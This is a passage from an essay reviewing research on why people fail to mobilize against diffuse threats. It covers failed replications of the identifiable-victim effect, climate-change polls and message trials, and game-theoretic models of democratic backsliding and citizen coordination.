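Small studies appear to have raised even that modest average. The largest study in the collection, with 12,802 participants, had a correlation of .004. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalyzed the collection and found moderate evidence of publication bias. They corrected for it with the same disputed method used in the reanalysis of construal-level theory and estimated a correlation of .002 (0 to .004), but the largest study's uncorrected result is almost the same.

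Maier, Wong and Feldman also ran a new test of the comparison between the girl and the hunger statistics, published as *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2024). They measured the share of the variation in donations that identification explained, after setting aside the other things they varied. That share was .06 in the original experiment. In the new one it was .000, with a 95 percent interval from .000 to .003, according to FORRT's entry on *Sympathy and callousness* in its online atlas of replications. Even the top of the interval corresponds to a d of about 0.11, compared with about 0.5 in the original. The new test was a conceptual replication. It tested the same idea without copying every detail, so some feature of the original setting could still matter.

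Majumder and colleagues (2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's study more closely, and FORRT also lists their attempt as failed. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after planned exclusions. Participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names, ages and photographs, and imagined giving away some of a $5 payment. The effect of identification did not depend on the number of children. That interaction explained .001 of the variation in donations, with a 90 percent interval from 0 to .003, compared with .062 in the original. The number of children alone explained .002 (0 to .007), and feelings of distress showed the same pattern.

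Majumder and colleagues did find one difference when they added versions that specified whether the children were American or Russian. Participants offered the Russian children less than the American ones (d = 0.24), and offered the identified Russian children less than children about whom they knew nothing (d = 0.19). Identifying a victim can therefore reduce help if people learn that the victim belongs to another group. This could matter in a divided country, where readers of a profile of a sacked judge also learn which party she is thought to favour.

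People may give to identified victims because they care about them or because refusing would make them feel guilty. Vu and colleagues tried to separate these motives in a registered report with two experiments and 3,671 participants. Each participant chose either 60 pence for themselves and 10 pence for a real child in poverty, or 50 pence for each. Some saw all four amounts. Others saw only their own payment but could click a button at no cost to find out what the child would receive. There was an even chance that the option paying them more was also better for the child. Someone who cares about the child should click, while someone who only wants to avoid guilt has a reason not to.

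More than 90 percent of participants took the generous option when they saw every amount. When they had to click to see this information, over half chose not to, and generous choices fell to roughly 60 percent in cases where the child's interests conflicted with their own. Participants who clicked were generous at least 95 percent of the time, while those who did not were generous 26 to 39 percent of the time. So guilt, or the wish to think well of oneself, explained some of the giving.

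People were about as generous to identified children as to unidentified ones. With full information, 93 percent were generous to a child whom the researchers had already selected and 92 percent to one they had yet to select. In the second experiment, 91 percent were generous to a child with a name and photograph and 93 percent to a child without them. People also avoided the information at about the same rate in every version. Because identification didn't increase giving, Vu and colleagues couldn't determine whether concern or guilt would have caused an increase.

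Wilful ignorance may have more bearing on diffuse threats than the effect the researchers set out to explain. A citizen can easily skip an article about registration deadlines, and she has a reason to if she suspects that reading it would oblige her to act. It is harder to avoid learning about soldiers in the street. This argument extrapolates from experiments in which people made ten-pence decisions about a stranger's child, whereas the citizen has a stake of her own in knowing the rules, because they also affect her vote.

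### What might survive outside an experiment

A ceiling effect weakens the failed tests, since many participants were already close to the most generous answer. In the study by Majumder and colleagues, people offered around $3 of the $5 on average, and about 36 percent of those who read about an identified American child or children offered all of it. Kogut and Ritov, by contrast, had let students name any sum. The money in Majumder and colleagues' study was also imaginary. Vu and colleagues used real money, but more than nine in ten people already shared it, so showing a photograph could not increase that number by much.

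These ceilings could hide a modest effect, but they don't explain why the evidence is also weak elsewhere. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, describes a working paper by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam that reviewed repeated tests of fundraising methods. The identifiable-victim effect failed in field experiments and in a registered report. The tests did support "unit asking", a related technique in which fundraisers ask donors to consider helping one person before deciding how many to help. Thinking about one person may therefore still be a useful step toward helping a group, even if a single beneficiary does not attract more money than statistics do.

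The experiments also don't test whether an identified victim draws people's attention to a problem in the first place. In each of them, the researchers showed everyone an appeal and measured what people did after reading it. This tests whether an identified victim makes people care more about a problem they are already looking at. A newspaper photograph might matter earlier, by getting people to look at all. It could also help people act together, because millions see it on the same day and know that others have seen it.

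Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old boy who drowned while trying to reach Europe, is an example of an identified victim. A photograph of his body on a Turkish beach went around the world. *Know Your Nuggets*, a blog post about the identifiable-victim effect, reports that the charity Migrant Offshore Aid Station received fifteen times its usual donations within 24 hours. If that figure is right, the effect was far larger than any in the experiments.

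This doesn't show that identification caused the rise, because the photograph also brought a great deal of news coverage, and many donors may have been hearing about the crisis or that charity for the first time. One charity's figure for one day can't show how long the increase lasted or whether the money would otherwise have gone to other causes. People also remember the pictures that had an effect, while pictures of other drowned children drew little notice. A better test would track donations and searches for news after many photographs, including forgotten ones, and compare them with those after equally prominent reports that had no identified victim. The idea that real photographs succeed where experimental appeals fail remains a conjecture until such evidence supports it.

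### From helping a sufferer to resisting a rule

None of the experiments by Small, Kogut, Majumder, Vu and their colleagues described a victim of censorship, arrest or lost voting rights. *Psychic numbing and mass atrocity* (Slovic, Zionts and colleagues, 2013) extends the idea of numbing to mass violations of rights, such as those in Darfur. However, its argument is based on research into how people respond to numbers, and its cases involve killing on a vast scale. A change to a voter registration deadline involves no comparable death toll to which people could become numb.

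Giving money is also a poor model of resistance. A donor in these studies could privately put a few dollars in an envelope and be finished. Resisting the thirtieth rule would demand more of the voter, and she would need others to join her. She would also be protecting something of her own. Even a reliable effect on donations would be evidence about the caring step of mobilization, but very little evidence about whether people act together.

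Sympathy may not be the most useful emotion for someone trying to mobilize people against a diffuse threat. Small and Loewenstein noted that people tend to pity a victim who is not responsible for a misfortune and to feel anger toward somebody who could have acted otherwise. They suggested that people might be angrier at a wrongdoer who had already been singled out, just as they seemed to be more generous to a victim who had been. Small and colleagues describe a later experiment in which people were angrier at identified wrongdoers and punished them more, and the anger helped explain the punishment. According to Kogut and Ritov, this happened even when participants learned nothing meaningful about the person they were punishing.

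People may therefore be more likely to mobilize against a threat to freedom when they can identify a culprit than when they can identify a victim. This fits the earlier finding that people who join collective action tend to feel that someone has wronged their group. But the work on culprits comes from the same line of research as the findings on victims that later failed to replicate, so it needs an equally large retest before anyone builds a campaign on it. A culprit would also be hard to identify for the forty rules, because a ministry drafted each one, a majority in parliament voted for it and a court let it stand, which spreads the blame over several hundred people.

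Naming the country's leader would solve that problem for the leader's opponents, but it might lead supporters to defend rules they had never thought about. Some protests have followed one person's death, but such a death often provides a culprit and a date as well as a victim, so it is hard to tell which of these led people to protest.

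## Climate change in opinion polls and large message trials

Most claims about how the public reacts to diffuse threats come from research on climate change. Researchers know much more about how people react to climate change than about how they react to lost freedoms. Pollsters have asked about climate change since at least the 1990s, and two recent trials tested messages about it on roughly 90,000 people.

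### Explanations for a lack of alarm

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert wrote the best-known explanation as a newspaper essay and reprinted it in a Random House blog post, *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006). Gilbert argued that the human brain evolved to respond to threats that are intentional, immoral (in the sense that they insult or disgust people), immediate and abrupt, and that terrorism has all four features while global warming has none. In Gilbert's account, intent explains why people worry more about anthrax, which kills almost nobody, than about influenza, which kills at least a quarter of a million people a year. To illustrate abruptness, Gilbert pointed out that drivers in Los Angeles had put up with decades of worsening traffic that would have caused an uproar if it had arrived in a single day. The essay supports these claims with examples, not experiments.

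Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, argued that people take precautions when a risk worries them, and that personal experience worries them more than statistics do. In experiments by Weber and colleagues, people chose between two decks of cards for real money. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, nine cards in ten paid $10 and the rest paid nothing. When people read a description of the decks, 72 percent preferred the $9 deck, but only 24 percent did when they had to learn about the decks by turning over cards.

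Weber argued that people who learn from experience give most weight to recent events, so they usually worry too little about rare bad outcomes and overreact when one has just happened. Someone who has never been through a flood will worry too little about floods, while someone who lost a home to one last month may worry too much. Weber expected most people to have too little experience of climate change to feel alarmed. Weber also cited construal-level theory, which has since done badly in large replications.

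In *Climate change and moral judgement* (2012), Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff argued that seeing climate change as a moral wrong takes deliberate reasoning, whereas most moral judgements come quickly. Nobody sets out to change the climate, so there is no obvious wrongdoer to condemn, and many of the victims live far away or have not been born yet. People who suspect that their own driving and heating are to blame also have a reason to play the problem down.

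### Whether climate change feels distant

Each of these explanations relies partly on the idea that people see climate change as remote. In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) compared that idea with the evidence and concluded that most people already see climate change as happening now and close by.

Reynolds (2024) discusses 27 opinion polls in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* Of these, 12 showed a consistent majority who thought that climate change had already begun or would begin within a few years, both in their country and in their local area. The other 15 did not necessarily contradict this, because the polls asked about different things. The environmental magazine Grist reports that in a 2019 poll covering more than a hundred countries, nearly 70 percent of people saw climate change as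 a risk to their own country within 20 years, and 41 percent called the threat very serious. Even in 1997, 48 percent of Americans told Gallup that global warming was already happening.

Poll answers depend heavily on the wording. In one poll, 82 percent of Europeans, 76 percent of Americans and 98 percent of Chinese respondents said climate change affected their everyday lives. In a British poll, only 21 percent said it had already affected them significantly. Both results could be accurate, since a person can notice hotter summers without suffering much from them. The polls are evidence against the idea that most people think of climate change as a problem for the next century, but they are consistent with Weber's view that few people have had an experience bad enough to frighten them.

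In Australia, at least, concern about climate change seems to follow experience. The psychologist Ben Newell reports in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* that the share of Australians who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24 percent in 2018 to 42 percent in 2022, and links the rise to the bushfires of 2019–20. Two polls cannot separate the effect of living through the fires from that of seeing them on the news, and neither measured whether the newly worried acted on their concern.

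Van Valkengoed and colleagues found no consistent link between how distant people think climate change is and how much they do about it. If distance were a major barrier, people who see climate change as more distant should do less. In some studies they were less likely to act or to support climate policies, but in others distance made no difference, and in a few they were more willing to act. For example, people who expected severe consequences for society but mild ones for themselves tended to support climate policy strongly, especially if they thought developing countries would suffer. This fits Brügger and colleagues' argument that distance need not make people less willing to act.

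The Groningen team also reviewed 30 experiments that tried to make climate change feel closer. Grist reports that more than 80 percent found no evidence that this increased support for climate policies, donations or greener habits. A count like this can miss small effects, and it implies that up to five of the experiments did find something. If closeness never mattered, chance should have produced a significant result in the expected direction in only about one of the 30, although journals' preference for positive results could explain the rest. These results rule out a large, general effect but not a small one in some settings.

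The same review found that only 6 percent of guides advising scientists, officials and health workers to talk about local effects mentioned how weak the evidence was. A handbook for members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body of climate experts, says that people see global warming as distant from their daily experience. Van Valkengoed traces part of this belief to a misreading of a 2011 British survey, "The Psychological Distance of Climate Change". Authors often cite it as evidence that people feel remote from the problem, but more than half of its respondents expected to see effects where they lived.

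Van Valkengoed worries that repeating the myth could do harm, because people who believe nobody else cares may see less point in acting themselves. This is plausible, but a large trial that told people how many others were concerned gives it little support.

### The trial in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage of literature instead. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a fact about the climate on social media. Finally, they could search up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and each completed page paid for one real tree.

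Reducing psychological distance raised belief by 2.3 points, with a 94 percent credible range of 1.6 to 2.9. No other message raised it more. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. A gloomy message about the consequences of climate change raised willingness to share the fact by 12.1 percentage points. No message increased tree planting, and four appeared to reduce it, including the distance message, the gloomy message and the letter.

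The effect on belief was small partly because many people were already convinced. Belief averaged 85.7 points, and reducing distance helped most among people who were unsure. The tree task also left many people no room to improve, since 53 percent of the control group completed all eight pages. This limit could hide an increase, but it can't explain why some messages made people plant fewer trees.

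Time may explain why some messages reduced tree planting. Those messages also took the longest, and people who had already spent several minutes writing a letter may have wanted to finish. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five messages increased tree planting, but the message about reducing distance was not one of them. They also suggest that vivid consequences could make planting a few trees seem pointless, though they did not test this. If they are right, a campaign that makes a threat feel closer without offering a believable way to stop it could discourage people.

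One of the 11 messages addressed van Valkengoed's worry by correcting people's underestimates of how much others cared. It had no effect on belief, policy support or sharing. It reduced tree planting in the main analysis but increased it after the adjustment for time.

The tree task is a poor measure of mobilization because people do it alone, as they would make a private donation. Boredom may also be why someone stops after three pages.

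### The American trial

Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, offered people actions closer to politics. They randomly assigned 31,324 US residents to one of 17 messages, most lasting about five minutes, or to a control video on tying knots. Participants could then sign a petition, write to their representative, donate money, subscribe to a campaign group's newsletter or share a video. They also rated how firmly they would commit to other actions, such as joining a climate march or moving their savings out of banks that fund fossil fuels.

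The control group shows how willing people were to act without seeing any message. Goldwert and colleagues counted 65 percent as committing to attend climate marches. Fewer took actions they could complete on the spot: 41 percent wrote to their representative, 22 percent said they had subscribed to a newsletter and 19 percent said they had signed the petition. Many of the commitments to march were also weak. In the trial's supplement, *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, Goldwert and Vlasceanu report that the control group's average commitment to marching was 38 on a scale from 0 ("definitely not") to 100 ("definitely yes"). If both figures are right, the 65 percent averaged at most about 58.

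The most consistently effective message combined collective efficacy with the emotional rewards of taking part. It described successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's push for the climate measures in the Inflation Reduction Act, and told participants that acting for the climate would make them happier and help them make friends. It raised the average score from 32 to 42 on a 100-point scale combining actions that spread awareness (d = 0.30). Much of the scale consisted of stated commitments, so the increase does not mean that ten more people in every hundred took action.

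None of the messages dealt only with nearness, but several came close. In a quiz, people learned what climate change would cost their own household, and another message described it as a danger to health. In the letter exercise, participants were asked to write to a small child they knew, who would read the letter as a 30-year-old in 2055. Other messages focused on individuals. Some participants read stories about named people, including a senator who blocks climate spending to protect his wife's employer. Some watched residents fight a coal mine, and some imagined holding a young migrating bird that had fallen from the sky in Florida. The table compares these messages with the two most successful ones.

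| Message | Spreading awareness | Political action | Financial action | Commitment to march |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective efficacy and emotional rewards | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Purity of American nature | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Costs to one's own household | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Danger to health | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Letter to a child in 2055 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Stories about named people | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
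| Residents fighting a coal mine | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| A fallen bird | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Each number is the gain over the control group in points out of 100, with a margin of error of about two points, or three for commitment to march. The awareness score includes commitment to march.

Messages about personal harm made people more willing to act, but mostly in easier ways. The quiz on household costs raised commitment to talk about climate change by 7 points, but raised commitment to march by only 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the quiz's effect may have come from its ending, which listed actions and explained how effective they were, rather than from the message about personal harm.

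Stories about individuals seem to have had no special advantage either. The messages about the fallen bird and the residents near the mine raised donations by 7 and 6 points, but the two most successful messages each raised them by 7 without relying on an individual's story.

The purity message is a partial test of the second item on Gilbert's list. Participants saw burning sequoias and polluted air over the Great Smoky Mountains, and were asked how impure and disgusting they found the damage. The message was one of the few that worked on Republicans, whose financial action rose by 7 points. Disgust may therefore help people see a slow change as a wrong. The message that stressed Americans' shared guilt for past emissions had no detectable effect on any group of actions, as one would expect from Markowitz and Shariff's account.

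### How strong the evidence on efficacy is

The winning message's success is harder to interpret because it covered the same four actions that participants were offered minutes later. The researchers asked participants whether sharing a video, writing to an official, donating and marching could help, and told anyone who answered no to the questions about sharing and donating that they were wrong. Participants may have become more hopeful about collective action in general, or they may have done what they had just been told was useful. Goldwert and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best messages drew attention to collective action, and suggest testing that separately.

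Beliefs about efficacy appeared to explain part of the result, but which belief mattered more depended on the action. The sense that one's own actions matter accounted for about three times as much of the effect on spreading awareness as the sense that joint action works, while the latter mattered more for political action. Participants rated these beliefs only after deciding what to do, so writing to a senator, for example, may have led them to believe that letters work. Follow-up experiments that separated the two parts of the message give better evidence. They suggest that hope of success and the promise of good feelings each added to the effect, and that neither worked as well alone.

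Uneven dropout also affects the ranking. Of the 31,324 people who started, about 21,300 finished the actions. The share was 73 percent for the efficacy message, 61 percent for the knot video and 58 percent for the letter, which asked people to write at least a hundred words. Goldwert and Vlasceanu also report results adjusted for age, party, income and other details, which include only participants who stayed long enough to provide them. In these results, the efficacy message raised awareness actions by 7 points and the letter raised them by 6, while both raised political action by 3.

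The efficacy message was therefore not clearly more effective than writing a letter that makes the future feel close, at least among participants who finished. The comparison may overstate the letter's effect, because participants who gave up on writing it probably cared less about the climate than those who completed it. The evidence that the efficacy message works is stronger than the evidence for its rank, since its effect held up when the researchers corrected for dropout in two other ways. The effects of the purity and household-cost messages also held up.

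### What actions in an online survey can show

The trial assigned messages at random, so it can show that some messages made people readier to act in the next few minutes. Goldwert and colleagues also advertised it only as a "new research study", so it did not attract people who were already keen on the subject. But the participants belonged to a paid survey panel, and the researchers put every opportunity to act directly in front of them, whereas outside a survey people first have to find a petition to sign.

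The actions required little of participants, and donors gave away money that the researchers had supplied. The petition and newsletter figures depend on participants' own reports. Letters to representatives were a stronger measure, because the researchers delivered them, but the efficacy message made no clear difference to how many people wrote. It clearly raised only the share who wrote in favour of climate action, from about 34 to 38 percent. A patriotic message about preserving the American way of life had a larger effect, raising the share who wrote any letter from 41 to about 47 percent.

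An action's position in the survey affected engagement almost as much as the best message did. Participants were less willing to take an action the later it appeared. Moving it from the first page to the eighth lowered engagement by 8.8 points, and the drop was steeper for donations and letters. If a few extra pages can undo most of the gain from the best of 17 messages, that gain may not last through a week of work and childcare.

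The researchers invited everyone back after two weeks, and about a quarter did the follow-up. They found no difference between any message and the knot video, but warned that too few people had returned to detect one. Yet 8,161 people came back, about 450 in each of the 18 groups, which should almost always be enough to detect an effect as large as the original 0.30. So the gain in awareness had probably shrunk, although those who came back were younger than the original sample and saw slightly different actions. The smaller gain in political action could have lasted undetected.

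### What carries over to a loss of freedom

Research on climate change shows that people can regard a diffuse threat as serious and near and still do little about it. This suggests that the main barriers are the later steps of mobilization, caring enough to act and acting together. The Dutch campaign against cruise missiles lost most of its sympathizers at the same stage. The evidence does not show which of the two steps matters more. It is easy to tell a pollster that climate change is a very serious threat, and someone who does may still care more about the rent, or may care a great deal but think that marching is useless. The success of the efficacy message gives some support to the second possibility, but only for actions that took a few minutes.

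High concern about climate change also does not prove that people notice diffuse threats on their own. The IPCC had already declared that humans were affecting global temperatures by the time of Gallup's 1997 poll, and decades of news coverage and campaigning followed. The voter in the country of forty rules may have only a few lawyers and journalists to tell her what the thirtieth rule does, and the government has a reason to discredit them. Noticing the change and judging it a threat could still be the hardest steps for her.

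The greatest difference between the two cases is that a loss of freedom usually has an adversary. Gilbert wrote that if a "brutal dictator" had caused climate change, fighting it would be the nation's top priority. By that reasoning, the forty rules should alarm people more than rising temperatures do, because officials wrote them on purpose, rigging an election offends most people's sense of fairness, and the rules apply now. The rules lack only abruptness. Neither trial tested abruptness, but later experiments with graphs of freezing lakes have examined it.

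One message in the American trial blamed a culprit. In a recorded talk, a political scientist explained how the oil company BP had popularized the personal carbon footprint to shift attention away from big polluters. The message raised awareness actions by 4 points, political action by 3 and commitment to march by 1, less than the leading messages did. This is weak evidence against Gilbert, because a company protecting its profits is very different from a dictator, and the message also included the claim that organizing works.

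Unlike the climate, a government can also respond to its opponents, by choosing a dull justification for each new rule and arresting people who complain. On the other hand, citizens of one country can repeal a bad election law without waiting for other countries to cooperate, so they may have better grounds for believing that collective action works. Those grounds weaken as the rules accumulate. The efficacy message could point to a campaign that had pressured elected officials and won a law. After the fortieth rule, when the government can no longer lose an election, telling voters the same story would mislead them.

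## Models in which clear-headed citizens still fail to act

The explanations so far largely blame weak reactions to diffuse threats on how people perceive or feel about those threats. Economists and political scientists have also built models in which each citizen knows what she wants, weighs the evidence correctly and chooses the action that serves her best, yet the public still lets a government dismantle democracy. If such models describe real countries, a quiet public is not in itself evidence of a psychological bias.

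### Leaving the work to others

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, because each benefits if the effort succeeds, whether or not she helped. Economists call this the free-rider problem. It is worst when a harm is spread thinly across many people.

Suppose one of the forty rules lets ministers award public contracts without competition. It costs each of ten million taxpayers $10 a year, and ten favoured firms share the resulting $100 million. A taxpayer who spends a Saturday campaigning might raise the chance of repeal by one in 100,000. The expected saving is $1,000 a year for taxpayers as a whole, but only a hundredth of a cent a year for her. Each firm has $10 million a year at stake, which justifies hiring a lobbyist. So only the firms organize, even if every taxpayer understands the rule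 perfectly.

The same calculation applies to learning about the rule. An hour of reading gives the taxpayer almost no chance of changing anything, so she may sensibly skip it. If most people have never heard of the rule because they had little reason to look, a pollster might wrongly conclude that they failed to notice it because the change was gradual.

Olson thought large groups organize mainly when an organization offers its members something outsiders can't get, such as insurance or professional advice. Once a union or bar association has gained members and staff this way, it can also fight a bad law. Mobilization may therefore depend less on what the average citizen thinks than on which organizations exist and what their leaders notice. At Three Mile Island, sympathizers who didn't take part most often explained that they hadn't known a group existed.

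If free-riding were the whole explanation, hardly anyone would march or even vote, as Olson's logic implies. Millions of people do both, and some of them evidently value taking part. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, distinguishes "democratic free-riders", who value democracy but not the work of defending it, from "conditional defenders", who want to join in if enough other people will make the effort succeed. Conditional defenders are already convinced that democracy matters, but they need to know what everyone else will do.

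### Waiting for everyone else

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Officials respect limits on their power only when it is in their interest, so citizens have to be ready to act together against a violation. *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding* (Clayton 2022) draws two conditions from Weingast's model: citizens must agree on which rights are fundamental and on when somebody has violated one.

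An example with invented numbers shows why this agreement matters. Suppose every citizen gains 4 points if a bad rule is repealed. Anyone who joins a successful protest loses 1 point in time and effort, but a conditional defender also gains 2 points of satisfaction from joining. Anyone who joins a failed protest loses 3 points, perhaps through a fine or a lost job.

| Citizen's choice | Enough others protest | Too few others protest |
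|---|---|---|
| Conditional defender protests | 5 | −3 |
| Conditional defender stays home | 4 | 0 |
| Free-rider protests | 3 | −3 |
| Free-rider stays home | 4 | 0 |

The free-rider does better by staying home whatever other people do. The conditional defender gains 1 point by joining a protest that succeeds and loses 3 by joining one that fails, so she should join only if she is more than 75 percent sure that enough others will.

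When soldiers close the parliament, the citizen sees it happen and knows that everyone else has seen it too. If that makes her 90 percent sure of a large crowd, protesting is worth 4.2 points on average and staying home is worth 3.6. After the thirtieth rule, she may be just as angry and just as certain that the government is attacking democracy. But if she sees only a 40 percent chance of a large crowd, protesting is worth 0.2 points and staying home is worth 1.6, so she stays home.

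A bright line helps because people can see when a government has crossed it and can assume that others see it too. "No one may postpone an election" is a brighter line than "election officials must be impartial". In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A trigger event can create common knowledge. A well-informed lawyer may learn nothing from it about the government that she hadn't already worked out from its earlier rules, but she does learn that her neighbours now know it as well.

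Small steps prevent citizens from acting together against a ruler. Ingham quotes the political scientist James Fearon, who wrote in 2011 that elected rulers often undermine democracy in steps "too small to provide a clear signal that rebellion is called for". Some citizens miss the step, and those who notice it wonder how many others did.

Disputed steps can also weaken resistance to later ones. In 2016, Senate Republicans refused to hold hearings on Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee for the US Supreme Court, and Americans disagreed about whether this broke the rules. Ingham argues that in such disputes both camps may be sincere, but each has reason to suspect the other of putting party before democracy. If this suspicion lowers a conditional defender's confidence in other people from 80 to 70 percent, she will stay home at the next violation, even if it is blatant. This gives an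 aspiring autocrat a reason to pick fights over ambiguous rules.

Bright lines don't guarantee resistance either. Citizens who would resist if enough others did may all stay home because each expects the rest to, even if they all know that the country is full of people like them. The Chilean coup crossed a very bright line, but the resistance Allende hoped for never came. Protesters also risk far more if they fail against jets and soldiers than if the penalty is a fine.

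### Voters who see the erosion and accept it

A government can also erode democracy in full view. In *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2019) ask why people who stand to lose from backsliding don't react in time. In their model, as Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, the incumbent can tilt the rules in each period, and each tilt makes the incumbent more likely to stay in office even after losing the voters' support. Voters in the model value democracy only because it lets them replace a leader with a better one later.

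Voters' willingness to resist depends on who could replace the incumbent. The model places policies on a line, with the voters' favourite at 0, and measures their loss as the square of the distance from it. Under an incumbent at 0.3, for example, their loss is 0.09. A challenger either shares their views, for a loss of 0, or is an extremist at −1, for a loss of 1. If nine in ten challengers are extremists, the average loss under a randomly chosen replacement would be 0.9, ten times the loss under the incumbent. The right to replace the incumbent is then worth little to voters, and they may keep supporting the incumbent even as the incumbent repeatedly tilts elections. Luo and Przeworski call this route "populism" and write that citizens "knowingly consent" to it.

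Backsliding can also happen when the incumbent is very unpopular. Voters will then oppose the incumbent whoever the challenger is, so the incumbent can stay in office only by cheating, and cheating loses no votes the incumbent would otherwise have had. Democracy is safest between these extremes, where an incumbent has a fair chance of winning honestly and something to lose by cheating.

Clayton instead describes the model as one in which citizens realize too late that the incumbent is an autocrat. That doesn't fit the phrase "knowingly consent" or the review Luo later co-wrote, in which voters give up some democracy in exchange for policies they prefer.

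The political scientist Milan Svolik makes a similar case about real voters in *Polarization versus Democracy*. In Hungary and Turkey, the opposition and the press loudly criticized the leaders' illiberal tendencies, so voters had ample opportunity to remove them before it was too late. But voters may have heard this criticism without believing it. A voter who dismissed it as campaign talk was still uncertain, and her vote looks the same as that of someone who knowingly consented.

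### Leaders whose intentions are unclear

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) shows that backsliding can occur even if citizens fundamentally oppose authoritarian rule. In the paper's model, a leader may be an ideologue, who wants more power only to change policy, or a "closet autocrat", who also wants power for its own sake. Both types begin by proposing a reform of the country's institutions. Voters accept reforms up to a certain size, and they tolerate larger ones if they want big policy changes themselves or think closet autocrats are rare.

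A closet autocrat can exploit this by proposing the largest reform that voters will accept, which is also what an ideologue would propose. Voters then can't tell from the reform which kind of leader they have. A survey experiment in Poland supported the model's predictions. Grillo and colleagues note that the model implies established democracies are more exposed, other things being equal, because their citizens find it hard to believe that an elected leader could be an autocrat.

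The threat to democracy in Turkey's 2010 referendum was ambiguous. Somer and McCoy (2026) describe in *Alarm or Caution?* how the government put twenty-six constitutional amendments to a single vote. Most strengthened civil liberties and social rights, but several made it possible to pack the courts with loyalists. Many pro-democracy voters supported the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes", while others saw it as part of a pattern and warned of irreversible damage. Somer and McCoy contrast the referendum with Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union, which looked far more consequential but posed no imminent threat to democracy. Voters therefore can't judge the danger to democracy by how much a decision changes.

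Citizens can, however, learn from a series of steps how likely their leader is to be an autocrat. Suppose that 10 in every 100 leaders are autocrats, and that 60 percent of autocrats and 30 percent of other leaders take a mild step, such as lowering the retirement age for judges. The step will come from 6 of the 10 autocrats and 27 of the 90 others, so a voter who sees it should put the chance that her leader is an autocrat at 6 in 33, or 18 percent. Each further step that is twice as likely from an autocrat doubles the odds, as long as it provides separate evidence.

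| Mild steps so far | Odds that the leader is an autocrat | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% |

A voter who turns against the leader once the probability that the leader is an autocrat passes 50 percent will wait for the fourth step. If the third step gave the ruling party control of the vote count, she will be too late to vote the leader out. If the leader had instead begun with one blatant act, twenty times as likely from an autocrat, the odds would have jumped to 20 to 9, or 69 percent, while her vote could still make a difference. The four mild steps together are almost as strong evidence, since they are sixteen times as likely from an autocrat, but the fourth comes after the ruling party has taken control of the count.

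A careful voter might act before the probability that a leader is an autocrat reaches 50 percent. Waiting for 50 percent makes sense if removing a harmless leader would be as bad as keeping an autocrat. If keeping an autocrat would be four times as bad, she should act once the probability exceeds 20 percent, which happens after the second step, in time to stop him. But about 69 percent of the leaders she removed at that point would be harmless.

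A citizen also needs to know which step is the last one she can reverse, and none of the forty rules identifies it. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, argues that citizens who care about democracy can reasonably wait for clearer evidence of a leader's intentions, as long as they can still remove the leader later. Most of Yeung's American respondents eventually voted to remove a governor who kept committing violations.

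Uncertainty about the leader also makes it harder for citizens to coordinate. A voter who has followed all four steps puts the probability at 64 percent, but a neighbour who has heard of only two would put it at 31 percent. So the voter can't assume that her neighbours share her alarm.

### Why a warning may not settle the matter

A trusted monitor, such as a court or a newspaper, could help with both problems by announcing that the second step was a violation. Voters would then have better evidence about the leader and know that everyone else had it too, but they would have to judge the monitor as well as the leader.

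Opposition parties are poorly placed to warn of a threat to democracy because they are competing for the leader's job. Somer and McCoy note that citizens may think their motives are selfish. In a 2021 model by Miller, which Grillo and colleagues review, voters can't see a power grab and have to rely on warnings from a rival who will take office if they rise up. When voters are very ready to mobilize, the rival is tempted to make false accusations. An incumbent who expects false accusations anyway has less reason to avoid a power grab, so greater readiness to defend democracy can make it less stable.

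Even an honest monitor with no ambition for office can struggle in a model by the political scientists Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo, which Steimer (2026) describes in *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable*. Suppose 20 of 100 critics are hostile to the president and attack every questionable act. If the 80 honest critics speak up about half of these acts, a third of all the criticism comes from the hostile ones. If the honest critics demand stronger evidence and speak up about only a tenth, their criticism is better founded, but 71 percent of what voters hear comes from hostile critics. Gulotty and Luo call this the fake news effect.

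Voters' distrust of criticism disappears in a country where criticism reliably costs leaders their office. Leaders there avoid anything that looks like a power grab, so voters can take an accusation seriously whoever makes it. But distrust also sustains itself, because once voters ignore criticism, leaders stop avoiding questionable acts, and honest critics have more doubtful cases to sort through.

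### Matching the remedy to the cause

A vivid story, like that of the nurse turned away from the polls, might move people who don't care, but in these models it helps only if it changes what voters believe about the leader or about each other. Many people could be moved by it in private and still doubt that anyone else would march.

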